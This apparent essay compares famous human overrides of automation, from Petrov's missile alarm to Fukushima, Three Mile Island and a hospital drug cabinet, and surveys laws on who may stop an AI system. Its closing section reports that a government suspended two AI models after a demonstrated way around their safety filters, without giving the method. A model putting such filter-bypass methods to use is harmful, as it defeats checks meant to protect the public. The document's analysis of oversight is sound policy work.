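A worker can act reasonably and still lose their job. On a January night in 2009, the brakes on Alphonse Maddin's trailer froze beside an Illinois highway, and the heater in his truck didn't work. He reported the problem and waited for a repair crew, but after a few hours his torso was numb and he couldn't feel his feet. His supervisor told him to drag the trailer or stay with it. Maddin unhitched it and drove away to get warm, then came back about 15 minutes later when the repair crew arrived. His employer, TransAm Trucking, fired him within a week for abandoning the load.

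Federal law protects truck drivers who refuse to operate a vehicle because they reasonably fear that its condition will cause serious injury. The Labor Department's review board ordered TransAm to reinstate Maddin with back pay, and a federal appeals court upheld the order two to one in 2016. The majority accepted that Maddin had refused to operate the vehicle as his employer demanded. Judge Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that Maddin had operated the truck by driving it away.

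The majority's reading fits the purpose of the law much better, since a driver shouldn't have to choose between dragging a trailer with locked brakes and freezing beside it. But the case was close, and the majority relied on deference to agencies, a principle the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A driver in the same position now would have to persuade the judges directly. Maddin also waited more than seven years for the court to rule in his favor.

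Under the Energy Reorganization Act, nuclear workers can complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of a reprisal, and the department can order the company to reinstate them. The Act doesn't protect an employee who deliberately violates nuclear safety requirements without the employer's direction. A proper 50.54(x) departure is not a violation, but an operator who misjudges the conditions might lose both this protection and the argument that the departure was permitted. In most other private workplaces, a worker has only 30 days to file a safety complaint and depends on the Labor Department to bring the case.

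These laws also offer little help against less obvious reprisals. A worker who stops a job may get worse shifts or miss a promotion months later, and will struggle to prove why. Offshore, where contractors often move from job to job, a company may not ask for the worker again.

### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

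One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where operators relied on a light that seemed to show a valve was closed. The valve was stuck open, and the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators had full authority over the emergency cooling, and so had control in the ordinary sense, but they lacked the information to use it well and wrongly reduced the cooling.

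Authority alone is therefore a poor test of blame. A person also needs a working control, information good enough to show when to use it, and time to act. The controller at Überlingen had authority over both aircraft, but lacked the equipment and the time to use it well. A man who had lost his family in the collision later killed the controller, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic company of negligent homicide.

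The idea applies less well when the operator had all four. A captain who continues an unstable approach on a clear day, with an alert copilot and plenty of fuel, can usually go around. The airline may have encouraged the habit, and should answer for that, but the captain still made a poor decision.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is harder to classify. A test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving equipment hit her as she crossed a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The self-driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company.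 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez had the authority to brake, a pedal to do it with and probably enough time. She would also have had the information she needed if she had been watching the road. That makes her more responsible than Elish's definition suggests. Her share of the blame still looks too large, because Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked, and people are known to be bad at this.

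Stop-work authority can create a similar problem. After an accident, a manager can point out that everyone on the site had the power to stop the job. A reviewer should check what happened to the last few people who stopped a job before accepting that as a reason to blame the crew.

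## Which overrides were vindicated, and which were condemned?

Of six well-known overrides, investigators or later opinion have largely vindicated three, which involved a Soviet missile warning, seawater pumped into a Japanese reactor, and stall protection that activated falsely on a Lufthansa flight. The three condemned overrides took place at the Three Mile Island reactor, on a British steam train, and in a Tennessee hospital. The official findings are more mixed than this division suggests.

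### Stanislav Petrov and the missile warning

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker outside Moscow. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Petrov decided that it was false. BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) describes this decision as a breach of his instructions. By his own account, he phoned headquarters and reported the alarm as a malfunction, not an attack.

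Petrov had about ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project. He knew the system well because he spent most of his working time fine-tuning its software. He later said a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Radar operators had seen nothing, but that was weak evidence because missiles from the United States would not yet have risen into the radars' view. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* calls his judgment a hunch, and Petrov put the odds at about even.

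An even chance that the alarm was false was probably enough to justify overriding it, because reporting an attack would not have stopped missiles already in flight but could have helped to start a nuclear war if there were none. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

The evidence for what Petrov knew in the bunker, and why he decided as he did, comes mostly from Petrov himself. An account held by the National Security Archive, for example, relies on his interviews with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. The false alarm itself doesn't depend on his word, because Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, made the incident public in the 1990s.

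Petrov's importance is also disputed. He told the BBC that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake". Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no launch decision could rest on a single warning system, because other sources had to confirm the attack. Russia had an obvious interest in making its nuclear forces sound safe, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, Petrov prevented one dangerous step, but others would have had to follow before a launch.

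No published official verdict cleared him. By his account, his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook. Journalists and peace organizations vindicated him years later.

### Seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

At Fukushima Daiichi, plant manager Masao Yoshida disobeyed an order from people, not from a machine. The tsunami of March 11, 2011, had cut power to Unit 1's instruments and cooling controls. Fire engines pumped about 80 tons of fresh water toward the reactor before the supply ran out the next afternoon. Yoshida had already decided to switch to seawater, with the approval of the president of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), but an explosion then wrecked the hoses. Workers laid new ones among radioactive debris and started pumping seawater at 7:04 pm.

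Meanwhile, Prime Minister Naoto Kan was asking whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations describes what followed in its interim account, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO engineer at Kan's office, thought the hoses were still damaged and told those at the meeting they had an hour or two to decide. When he phoned Yoshida and learned that pumping had begun, he asked him to stop. TEPCO's headquarters agreed that pumping could not continue without Kan's approval.

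Yoshida feared that if the pumping stopped, nobody could say when it would resume. He called over the man in charge of it and spoke quietly so the microphone on the video link to headquarters would not pick him up. He said he was about to order a stop, "but do not stop it". Then he gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear. The workers kept pumping. Kan soon approved the seawater injection, and at about 8:20 Yoshida announced that it was resuming.

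Yoshida had more authority than this scene suggests. TEPCO said in 2012 that the site superintendent has the authority to carry out emergency measures, while headquarters provides staff, equipment and technical support. According to a press report in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, the company's president would normally have to approve a decision this important, but the president had approved using seawater at about noon. About an hour before the pumping started, the industry minister had also verbally ordered TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater. Headquarters knew of this order, which was legally valid, and Yoshida was doing what it required when he disobeyed headquarters.

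The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) criticized TEPCO's managers for rushing to ask for a suspension without much thought. It concluded that on-site action should be left first to the nuclear operator, which has the technical knowledge and the best view of the situation. Because "operator" here means the company, this principle settles a dispute between TEPCO and the prime minister but not one between Yoshida and his bosses. TEPCO came closer to settling the latter when it acknowledged that headquarters had confused the work at the plant by putting an outsider's opinion ahead of the superintendent's judgment.

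The result does little to vindicate Yoshida. A later study by TEPCO found that the fuel had probably melted through the bottom of the reactor vessel before the seawater injection started, and that most of the water probably never reached the reactor. TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1* estimated that about a third did, or 10.8 of every 32.4 cubic meters. That estimate may be too high, because it assumed a pump pressure about twice the lowest recorded the next morning.

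TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* lists the call to suspend at about 7:25 p.m. If the workers had stopped pumping then and resumed at 8:20, the reactor would have received about 10 cubic meters less water, based on the estimated rate. Later that evening, the pumping stopped for about two hours anyway.

Yoshida couldn't have known any of this, and he was right to keep pumping given the information he had. He knew the reactor had no other cooling, the hoses had taken hours to lay, and nobody had promised him a restart time.

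Yoshida's deception is harder to defend. TEPCO told the public that the pumping had stopped, and corrected this only after questioning him in late May, 75 days after the event, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (2011). The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported that some people criticized him for acting alone while others credited him with keeping the crisis from getting worse.

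If the seawater had caused a problem that evening, the experts advising from Tokyo would have looked for the wrong cause. Yoshida could have refused openly and cited his authority over emergency measures, but headquarters might then have overruled him or given the order directly to his staff. The secrecy may therefore have kept the water flowing, but a company can't run an emergency without knowing which of its orders people are following.

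### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On November 5, 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao with 109 people on board. Eight minutes after take-off, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. These small vanes turn with the air to show the angle at which it meets the aircraft.

The flight computers compare the three readings and reject one that differs too much from the average. This works well if one sensor fails. Here the two frozen sensors gave similar readings, so the computers eventually rejected the reading from the only working sensor.

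The frozen reading was harmless at first. But the stall protection triggers at a lower angle as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. As the aircraft climbed and sped up, that angle fell to 4.2 degrees, below the stuck reading of 4.5 degrees. When the copilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the protection pushed the nose down. The copilot pulled the sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over after about 45 seconds, pulled the stick all the way back and leveled off at 27,000 feet.

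According to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), the commander stopped the descent in about a minute by pulling back on the stick. The crew switched off an air-data unit, one of the three that pass sensor readings to the flight computers, 54 minutes later because the commander still had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

The crew used those 54 minutes well. They checked the airspeed against the expected settings for pitch and engine power and found it correct. They found no suitable procedure in the handbook, reset two computers without effect, and sent text messages to the airline's technicians. The technicians first suggested that, if necessary, the crew switch off the third air-data unit, which was connected to the working sensor. Switching it off made no difference, so the crew switched it back on.

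The technicians then studied the sensor data and suggested that the other two sensors might have frozen. They warned that switching off the affected units would put the controls into a backup mode. The crew switched off one of the two units, and the controls changed to a mode without the stall protection. The crew no longer had to pull constantly, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

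The crew had no written procedure for this bypass, but the commander was responsible for the safety of the flight and had good evidence that the protection was acting on false data.

The BFU did not assign blame, which is not its job. The clearest official endorsement came from Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency. Just over a month after the flight, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, and the agency made the procedure mandatory the next day. Airbus warned that in some cases even a full pull on the stick might not stop the nose from dropping, so a crew in that situation could not wait for a text message.

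The agency's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) later dealt with replacing the sensors. Airbus says the false activation on Flight 1829 was the only one in more than 300 million flight hours with that sensor plate design. The protection is right far more often than a pilot who distrusts it would be, so the crew needed specific evidence to justify switching it off.

### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island also thought they had evidence that the automation was wrong. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system but stuck open, letting water escape. Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. Less than three minutes later,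 the operators switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. It normally contains water with a cushion of steam above it. They had learned in training never to let it fill completely, because without the cushion a small change in temperature can cause a damaging jump in pressure. The water level was rising, so they concluded that the system had too much water.

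The leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor itself.

Low pressure should have made the operators doubt the rising level, but they also had to deal with more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) blame an interface that obscured the reactor's actual state and a single-line printer that was too slow for real-time decisions. The crew took more than two hours to close off the leak. About half of the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped from the plant.

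The operators had authority over the pumps, and their training encouraged them to override the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the cooling on. It also found that poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room contributed to the mistake.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling when the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

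The override at Three Mile Island was wrong, but the Ohio crew had in effect provided a real-life substitution test. Comparable operators had done the same thing, so it is hard to call the Three Mile Island crew unusually careless. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC told plants of this design to keep the emergency cooling running until they met certain conditions, including that the water be at least 50°F below its boiling point. An operator can't determine that from the pressurizer level alone.

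### The steam train at Wootton Bassett

The crew of a steam-hauled charter train approaching Wootton Bassett junction in southwest England on March 7, 2015, had much less excuse. Their locomotive had a warning system that sounds a horn before a caution signal or speed restriction and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds. The driver, Melvyn Cox, didn't respond in time to a warning for a temporary speed restriction, and the brakes came on.

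Cox should have let the train stop and then spoken to the signaller. Instead, the crew operated a valve that isolated the warning system and released the brakes. The valve also disabled a second safeguard, which brakes a train that passes a red signal.

Soon afterwards, Cox passed a caution signal without slowing enough. He braked when he saw the red signal ahead, but the train ran past it and stopped across the junction, on a main line used by high-speed trains. The train that the red signal was protecting had already gone through. Nobody was hurt, and nothing was damaged.

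The crew had no reason to think the protection system was faulty. It had braked the train, as designed, because Cox missed the warning. Letting the train stop would have delayed it by a few minutes.

The rail regulator prosecuted the driver, Cox, and his employer, West Coast Railway Company, and both pleaded guilty. In June 2016, the court gave Cox a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months, and fined the company £200,000. The regulator said the company had lacked the controls, training and monitoring to stop crews misusing the equipment.

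Prosecuting both was fair. Cox knew he was defeating a protection, and an unsupervised crew could easily have got used to doing it. There were no victims, so the case also shows that a court will sometimes punish the risk itself, though it probably wouldn't have heard about the isolated valve if the signal had been green.

### The medication cabinet at Vanderbilt

On December 26, 2017, nurse RaDonda Vaught went to collect a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Murphey was recovering from a brain bleed and anxious about a scan. The drugs were in an automated cabinet, which normally lets a nurse take only what a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An override lets the nurse take other drugs without waiting for approval.

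Vaught searched for "VE", the first letters of Versed, the sedative's brand name. The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so Versed was under "midazolam" and she didn't find it. She used the override, searched for "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected Murphey and left. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

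The cabinet had no fault that justified the override. A pharmacist had already approved the sedative, so Vaught could have found it under its generic name, midazolam. Murphey was not in immediate danger, and the scan could have waited.

Prosecutors also stressed that there were signs of the error after the override. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, while the sedative is already a liquid, and the vial's cap warned that the drug was a paralyzing agent. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation. She had already lost her nursing license.

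Vaught argued in her defense that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day. She told the state nursing board that the hospital had encouraged them while it was having trouble changing its records system, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. A hospital medication safety officer testified at trial that staff had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the death. Outside experts said that overrides were common in other hospitals, and that nurses should not have been able to get vecuronium so easily by override.

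If nurses have to override a cabinet to do ordinary work, they have less reason to see an override as a sign that they are doing something unusual. That is a good objection to treating the override itself as reckless. It is a weaker defense of Vaught's failure to read the vial, because reading it mattered even more once she had skipped the pharmacist's check.

Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it. Her hospital, Vanderbilt, didn't report the error to state or federal regulators as required, and the regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip the following year. A state investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore a heavy responsibility for the death, but prosecutors charged only Vaught. Many nurses said her conviction would discourage others from admitting errors. Kentucky passed a law in 2024 that protects health workers from criminal liability for errors, with exceptions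 for conduct such as gross negligence.

### The six cases side by side

In this table, "toward" means the act kept the system in a safe state or moved it closer to one, and "away" means the act removed something that kept the system safe.

| Case | Direction | Independent evidence that the automation or order was wrong | Could they undo it? | Time available | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
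| Petrov | Toward | Moderate: too few missiles, and a system he knew well | Only for a few minutes | About 10 minutes | Reported a malfunction at once, by his account |
| Fukushima | Toward | Strong: the reactor had no other cooling | Yes, by stopping the pumps | Minutes | Hidden for 75 days |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Away from a protection, but toward steady flight | Strong: correct airspeed and frozen readings | Yes, by switching the unit back on | Nearly an hour | Told technicians as it happened |
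| Three Mile Island | Away | Misleading: one rising level, despite low pressure | Yes, until the core overheated | Minutes at first, then over an hour | Open, in the control room |
| Wootton Bassett | Away | None | Yes, by resetting the valve | Seconds, but the train was already stopping | Drove on without telling the signaller |
| Vanderbilt | Away | Weak: a drug missing from a search | No, once injected | No emergency | Nurse at once, but not the hospital |

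If you judge the six overrides by outcome alone, you classify four correctly. You get Fukushima wrong, because the override was reasonable even though the core melted. You also get Wootton Bassett wrong, where nobody was hurt but the override was indefensible.

The direction of an override, meaning whether it removed a protection, separates the vindicated from the condemned slightly better. Petrov and Yoshida kept a dangerous system from getting worse, and all three condemned acts took away cooling, braking or a check. Lufthansa 1829 is the exception, because its crew was vindicated despite removing a protection. That crew had better evidence for overriding than the steam train's crew at Wootton Bassett. They had checked the airspeed, tried milder remedies and asked people who could read the sensor data, while the steam train's crew knew why the brakes had come on.

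Those two features suggest a rule that fits all six cases. An operator may act on fairly weak evidence to keep a system safe, but needs strong, independent evidence before removing a protection. Petrov's evidence would not have justified switching off a reactor's cooling.

The other three features are less useful for sorting the cases. For more than an hour, the operators at Three Mile Island could have turned the pumps back up, but this didn't help because they didn't know they had made a mistake. Time matters mainly because of how people use it. The Lufthansa crew used its time to look for the cause, while Vaught skipped a check even though she had no need to hurry.

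Whether operators disclosed their overrides hardly explains how they were judged, and honesty afterwards can't justify a bad override. Many people regard Yoshida as a hero even though he deceived his superiors for weeks. Vaught confessed immediately, and a jury convicted her.

### How much the comparison can prove

A rule that fits six cases may fit them by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a certain feature, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that the feature perfectly separated the vindicated overrides from the condemned ones. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 15 percent, and trying combinations of features makes a lucky fit much more likely. The rule about removing protections is supported by a good argument, but these cases only illustrate it.

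The entries in the table also depend on hindsight. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they were moving the reactor toward safety by keeping the pressurizer from filling, and would have written "toward" in the first column. A reviewer can reduce this problem by recording what the act physically did, such as cutting the flow of cooling water, before asking whether it was wise. The evidence column is harder to fill in fairly. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew had a controller's instruction that conflicted with the machine's command, and a reviewer who didn't know about the collision might have counted that instruction as good evidence.

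Famous cases are also a biased sample. Most became famous because of a disaster, a narrow escape or a trial, and someone chose these six because they contrast well. The three vindicated and three condemned overrides therefore don't show how often overrides are right.

A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose operators make 1,000 sound overrides and 100 unsound ones. Investigators look into 1 percent of the sound ones, because little usually happens afterwards, and half of the unsound ones. Their files will contain 10 sound overrides and 50 unsound ones. Someone who read only those files would think that five in six overrides were unsound, when the true figure is one in eleven.

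Successful overrides can be forgotten even when the stakes are very high. American warning systems falsely indicated a Soviet attack in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape, and again in June 1980, when a computer chip failed. Staff checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and dismissed the warnings. Few people could name any of those staff, perhaps because procedure required the checks and nobody had to disobey an order.

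Needless stops leave even less evidence. If Cox had let his train stop, the only trace would probably have been a few minutes of delay. Bad overrides that do no harm also go unnoticed, as the one at Davis-Besse nearly did, and so do the hospital overrides in which a nurse picked the right drug.

Organizations could get a fairer picture by reviewing a random sample of overrides. A hospital's drug cabinets record every override, so a reviewer could pick 200 from the past year and check whether each was necessary and whether the nurse took the right drug. A railway could do the same with its records of isolated safety equipment. These reviews would miss unrecorded bypasses and cases where someone should have overridden a system and didn't, but they would include the ordinary cases that never reach an investigator or a court.

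## What do AI laws say about who may stop a system?

A railway can review its records of isolated safety equipment because its rules specify who may isolate that equipment and when. AI laws are rarely that specific about who may stop a system. Perez compares these laws by asking which parts of a system someone can stop, who may stop them, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

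Anyone nearby who sees a person in danger on an escalator may stop the whole machine, and needs no expertise to do it. With an AI agent, different parties can stop different parts of the system. If a company's agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, the developer can cut off the underlying model, the company can revoke the agent's access to its bank account, and the bank can block the payments. A supplier may be the first to notice the mistake but can't stop the agent or the payments.

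### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets some of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or ranking emergency calls, or because it is a safety part in a product such as a lift. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops and supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

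Article 14 requires the provider of a system that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service to build it so that the people overseeing it can intervene, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under Article 14(4)(d), in the text that DATUREX reproduces, they must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A dispatcher could then send an ambulance first to a caller the system had ranked tenth, which would affect only a few callers. Article 14(4)(e) adds a way to interrupt the system for all callers, such as a stop button, that leaves it in a safe state.

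Article 26(2), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the ambulance service itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If the service has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the national regulator and the provider or distributor.

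"Reason to consider" is a low threshold, close to the reasonable expectation of harm that lets an offshore worker stop a job. The service doesn't have to prove a fault or wait until someone is hurt. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so a reviewer could later compare a dispatcher's decision with the ranking.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14(5) generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. One overseer can therefore block action on a match but can't approve it alone. Reactor rules similarly make stopping a reactor easier than restarting it.

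The Act allows fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, provided that people can oversee it (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). It doesn't require a person to approve everything a high-risk system does.

### Who orders a halt, on what evidence, and who restarts

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have authority but doesn't specify what that authority must cover. The ambulance service therefore has to decide whether a dispatcher may stop the ranking system alone or must call a manager first. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organize their own resources, which is sensible because a small clinic and a national bank can't use the same chain of command. But a deployer that never decides who may stop the system could repeat what happened at Clapham Common, where a station assistant kept asking for permission to open the train doors, although none was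 needed.

Regulators can't use the stop button themselves. Perez notes that they can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling a system already in use. But the company may get up to 15 working days to comply, and the regulator normally acts only if the company fails to. That is too slow in an emergency, such as when a system is sending ambulances to the wrong addresses.

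Much of the deployer's evidence comes from the provider, which writes the instructions and knows how the system works. Suppose dispatchers notice that callers with strong accents wait longer. The ambulance service could suspend the system on those waiting times alone, but it may be unable to find out why they differ. The service also decides for itself whether the threshold has been met, and if it relies on the rankings, it has a reason not to check carefully.

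The Act requires neither a test nor any particular person's approval before a restart. The ambulance service can switch the system back on once it no longer has reason to think the system is dangerous, perhaps on the word of the manager who wanted to keep it running.

It doesn't define a safe state either. For this system, a safe state should mean that dispatchers can see all waiting calls and rank them manually, because halting to a blank screen would be dangerous.

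A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system built by someone else becomes its provider. It must then supply a means of stopping the system, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. The developer must give the new provider information and technical access, but Perez observes that, under the Act, this help is mainly for proving compliance. The duty can therefore pass to a company that is less able to stop the system.

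### The 2026 delay

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
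|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety part of a regulated product, or such a product itself | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states not setting up their supervisors in time. These are fair reasons to delay a certification scheme but weaker reasons to delay the duty to suspend, because an ambulance service doesn't need a technical standard to stop using a system it believes is dangerous.

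The amendments did not change the wording of either article, but they let the Commission limit several duties, including those in Article 14, for products whose own safety rules give equal protection. They also require the Commission's guidelines on the Act to cover Article 26. Those guidelines would be a good place to explain who in an organization should be able to order a halt.

Many older systems will be exempt from these duties. The Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, and new units of the same model are also exempt. A supplier could therefore launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without a stop button. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

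The same law makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of many systems when the system and its underlying general-purpose model come from the same group of companies. The AI Office can order corrective action and impose daily penalties until the company complies. It is therefore the regulator that may act against, for instance, an assistant built by a large AI developer, but it has no direct means of stopping the system.

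### Robots and other machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets specific rules for stopping machines. A machine's stop control must take priority over its start control. Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. It must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, though it may allow someone to restart it. For self-driving machines, such as some warehouse vehicles, a supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position.

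The 2026 amendments move AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into this regulation. The Commission has to add AI requirements that reflect a list of the Act's articles, which includes Article 14 but not Article 26, and the requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled robot will therefore have to provide a way for people to intervene, but the factory that uses it won't have the AI Act's duty to suspend use. Workplace safety law may still require an employer to take a dangerous robot out of service.

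### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez examined forty documents that govern AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

| Law | Who stops, or orders a stop | What they stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer or deployer | A high-risk system, or their own use of it | Deployer has reason to consider it a risk |
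| Korea's informatization law | Provider or user, at a government agency's request | An intelligent information service | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's AI law | Operator, on the science minister's order | A breach of safety duties | After an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developer or provider, or a state agency | The system | A serious incident |
| China's generative AI rules | Provider or regulator | Illegal content, or the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct it |
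| China's rules on human-like AI | Provider or regulator | The service | A major security threat, or refusal to correct problems |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider and licensee | The licensee's use | Licensee disables required labeling |

Only the EU's law, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law deal with stopping an AI system while it runs. The others mostly deal with stopping a service or one customer's use of it.

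Korea comes closest to letting the government trigger an emergency stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown that nobody can perform. The law also doesn't put one agency in charge, so two agencies could send conflicting requests. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions this shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how it might work.

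Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities more clearly. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. The weakness is that agencies can normally use this power only after an incident, when some of the harm may already have happened.

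The count of seven understates the law's reach in practice because Perez left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. California used its vehicle rules to suspend Cruise's permits for driverless taxis, so a regulator can sometimes use an older power to stop an AI system when no AI law lets it do so.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law for stopping a running AI system. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to create one, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor. In early October, Perez listed it as referred to a House subcommittee.

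The bill would cover developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue, and require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures of this kind after a defined type of incident. The developer would also have to preserve the model and its operating data, which would help anyone reviewing the order later. The bill doesn't specify a sequence for the measures, although a badly sequenced shutdown can itself cause harm.

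An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, addressed that harm. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. California has since passed a law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

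### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released an AI model called Claude Fable 5. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. The public version had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

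The government cited its national security powers and pointed to a demonstrated way to get past the filters, but did not disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

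Anthropic's best argument, if true, is that people can get the same help from other models. A stop would then prevent little harm, so it would need stronger evidence to justify it. The absence of harm is a weaker argument, because the models had been available for only a few days and the government was trying to act before any harm occurred. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the government hasn't published the directive, and much of the public account comes from Anthropic.

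Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Press reports described a commitment to protocols for future releases. The filter addressed the stated reason for the stop, but other methods may still work.

Aviation has a clearer procedure. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it used a power written into law and published its order. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

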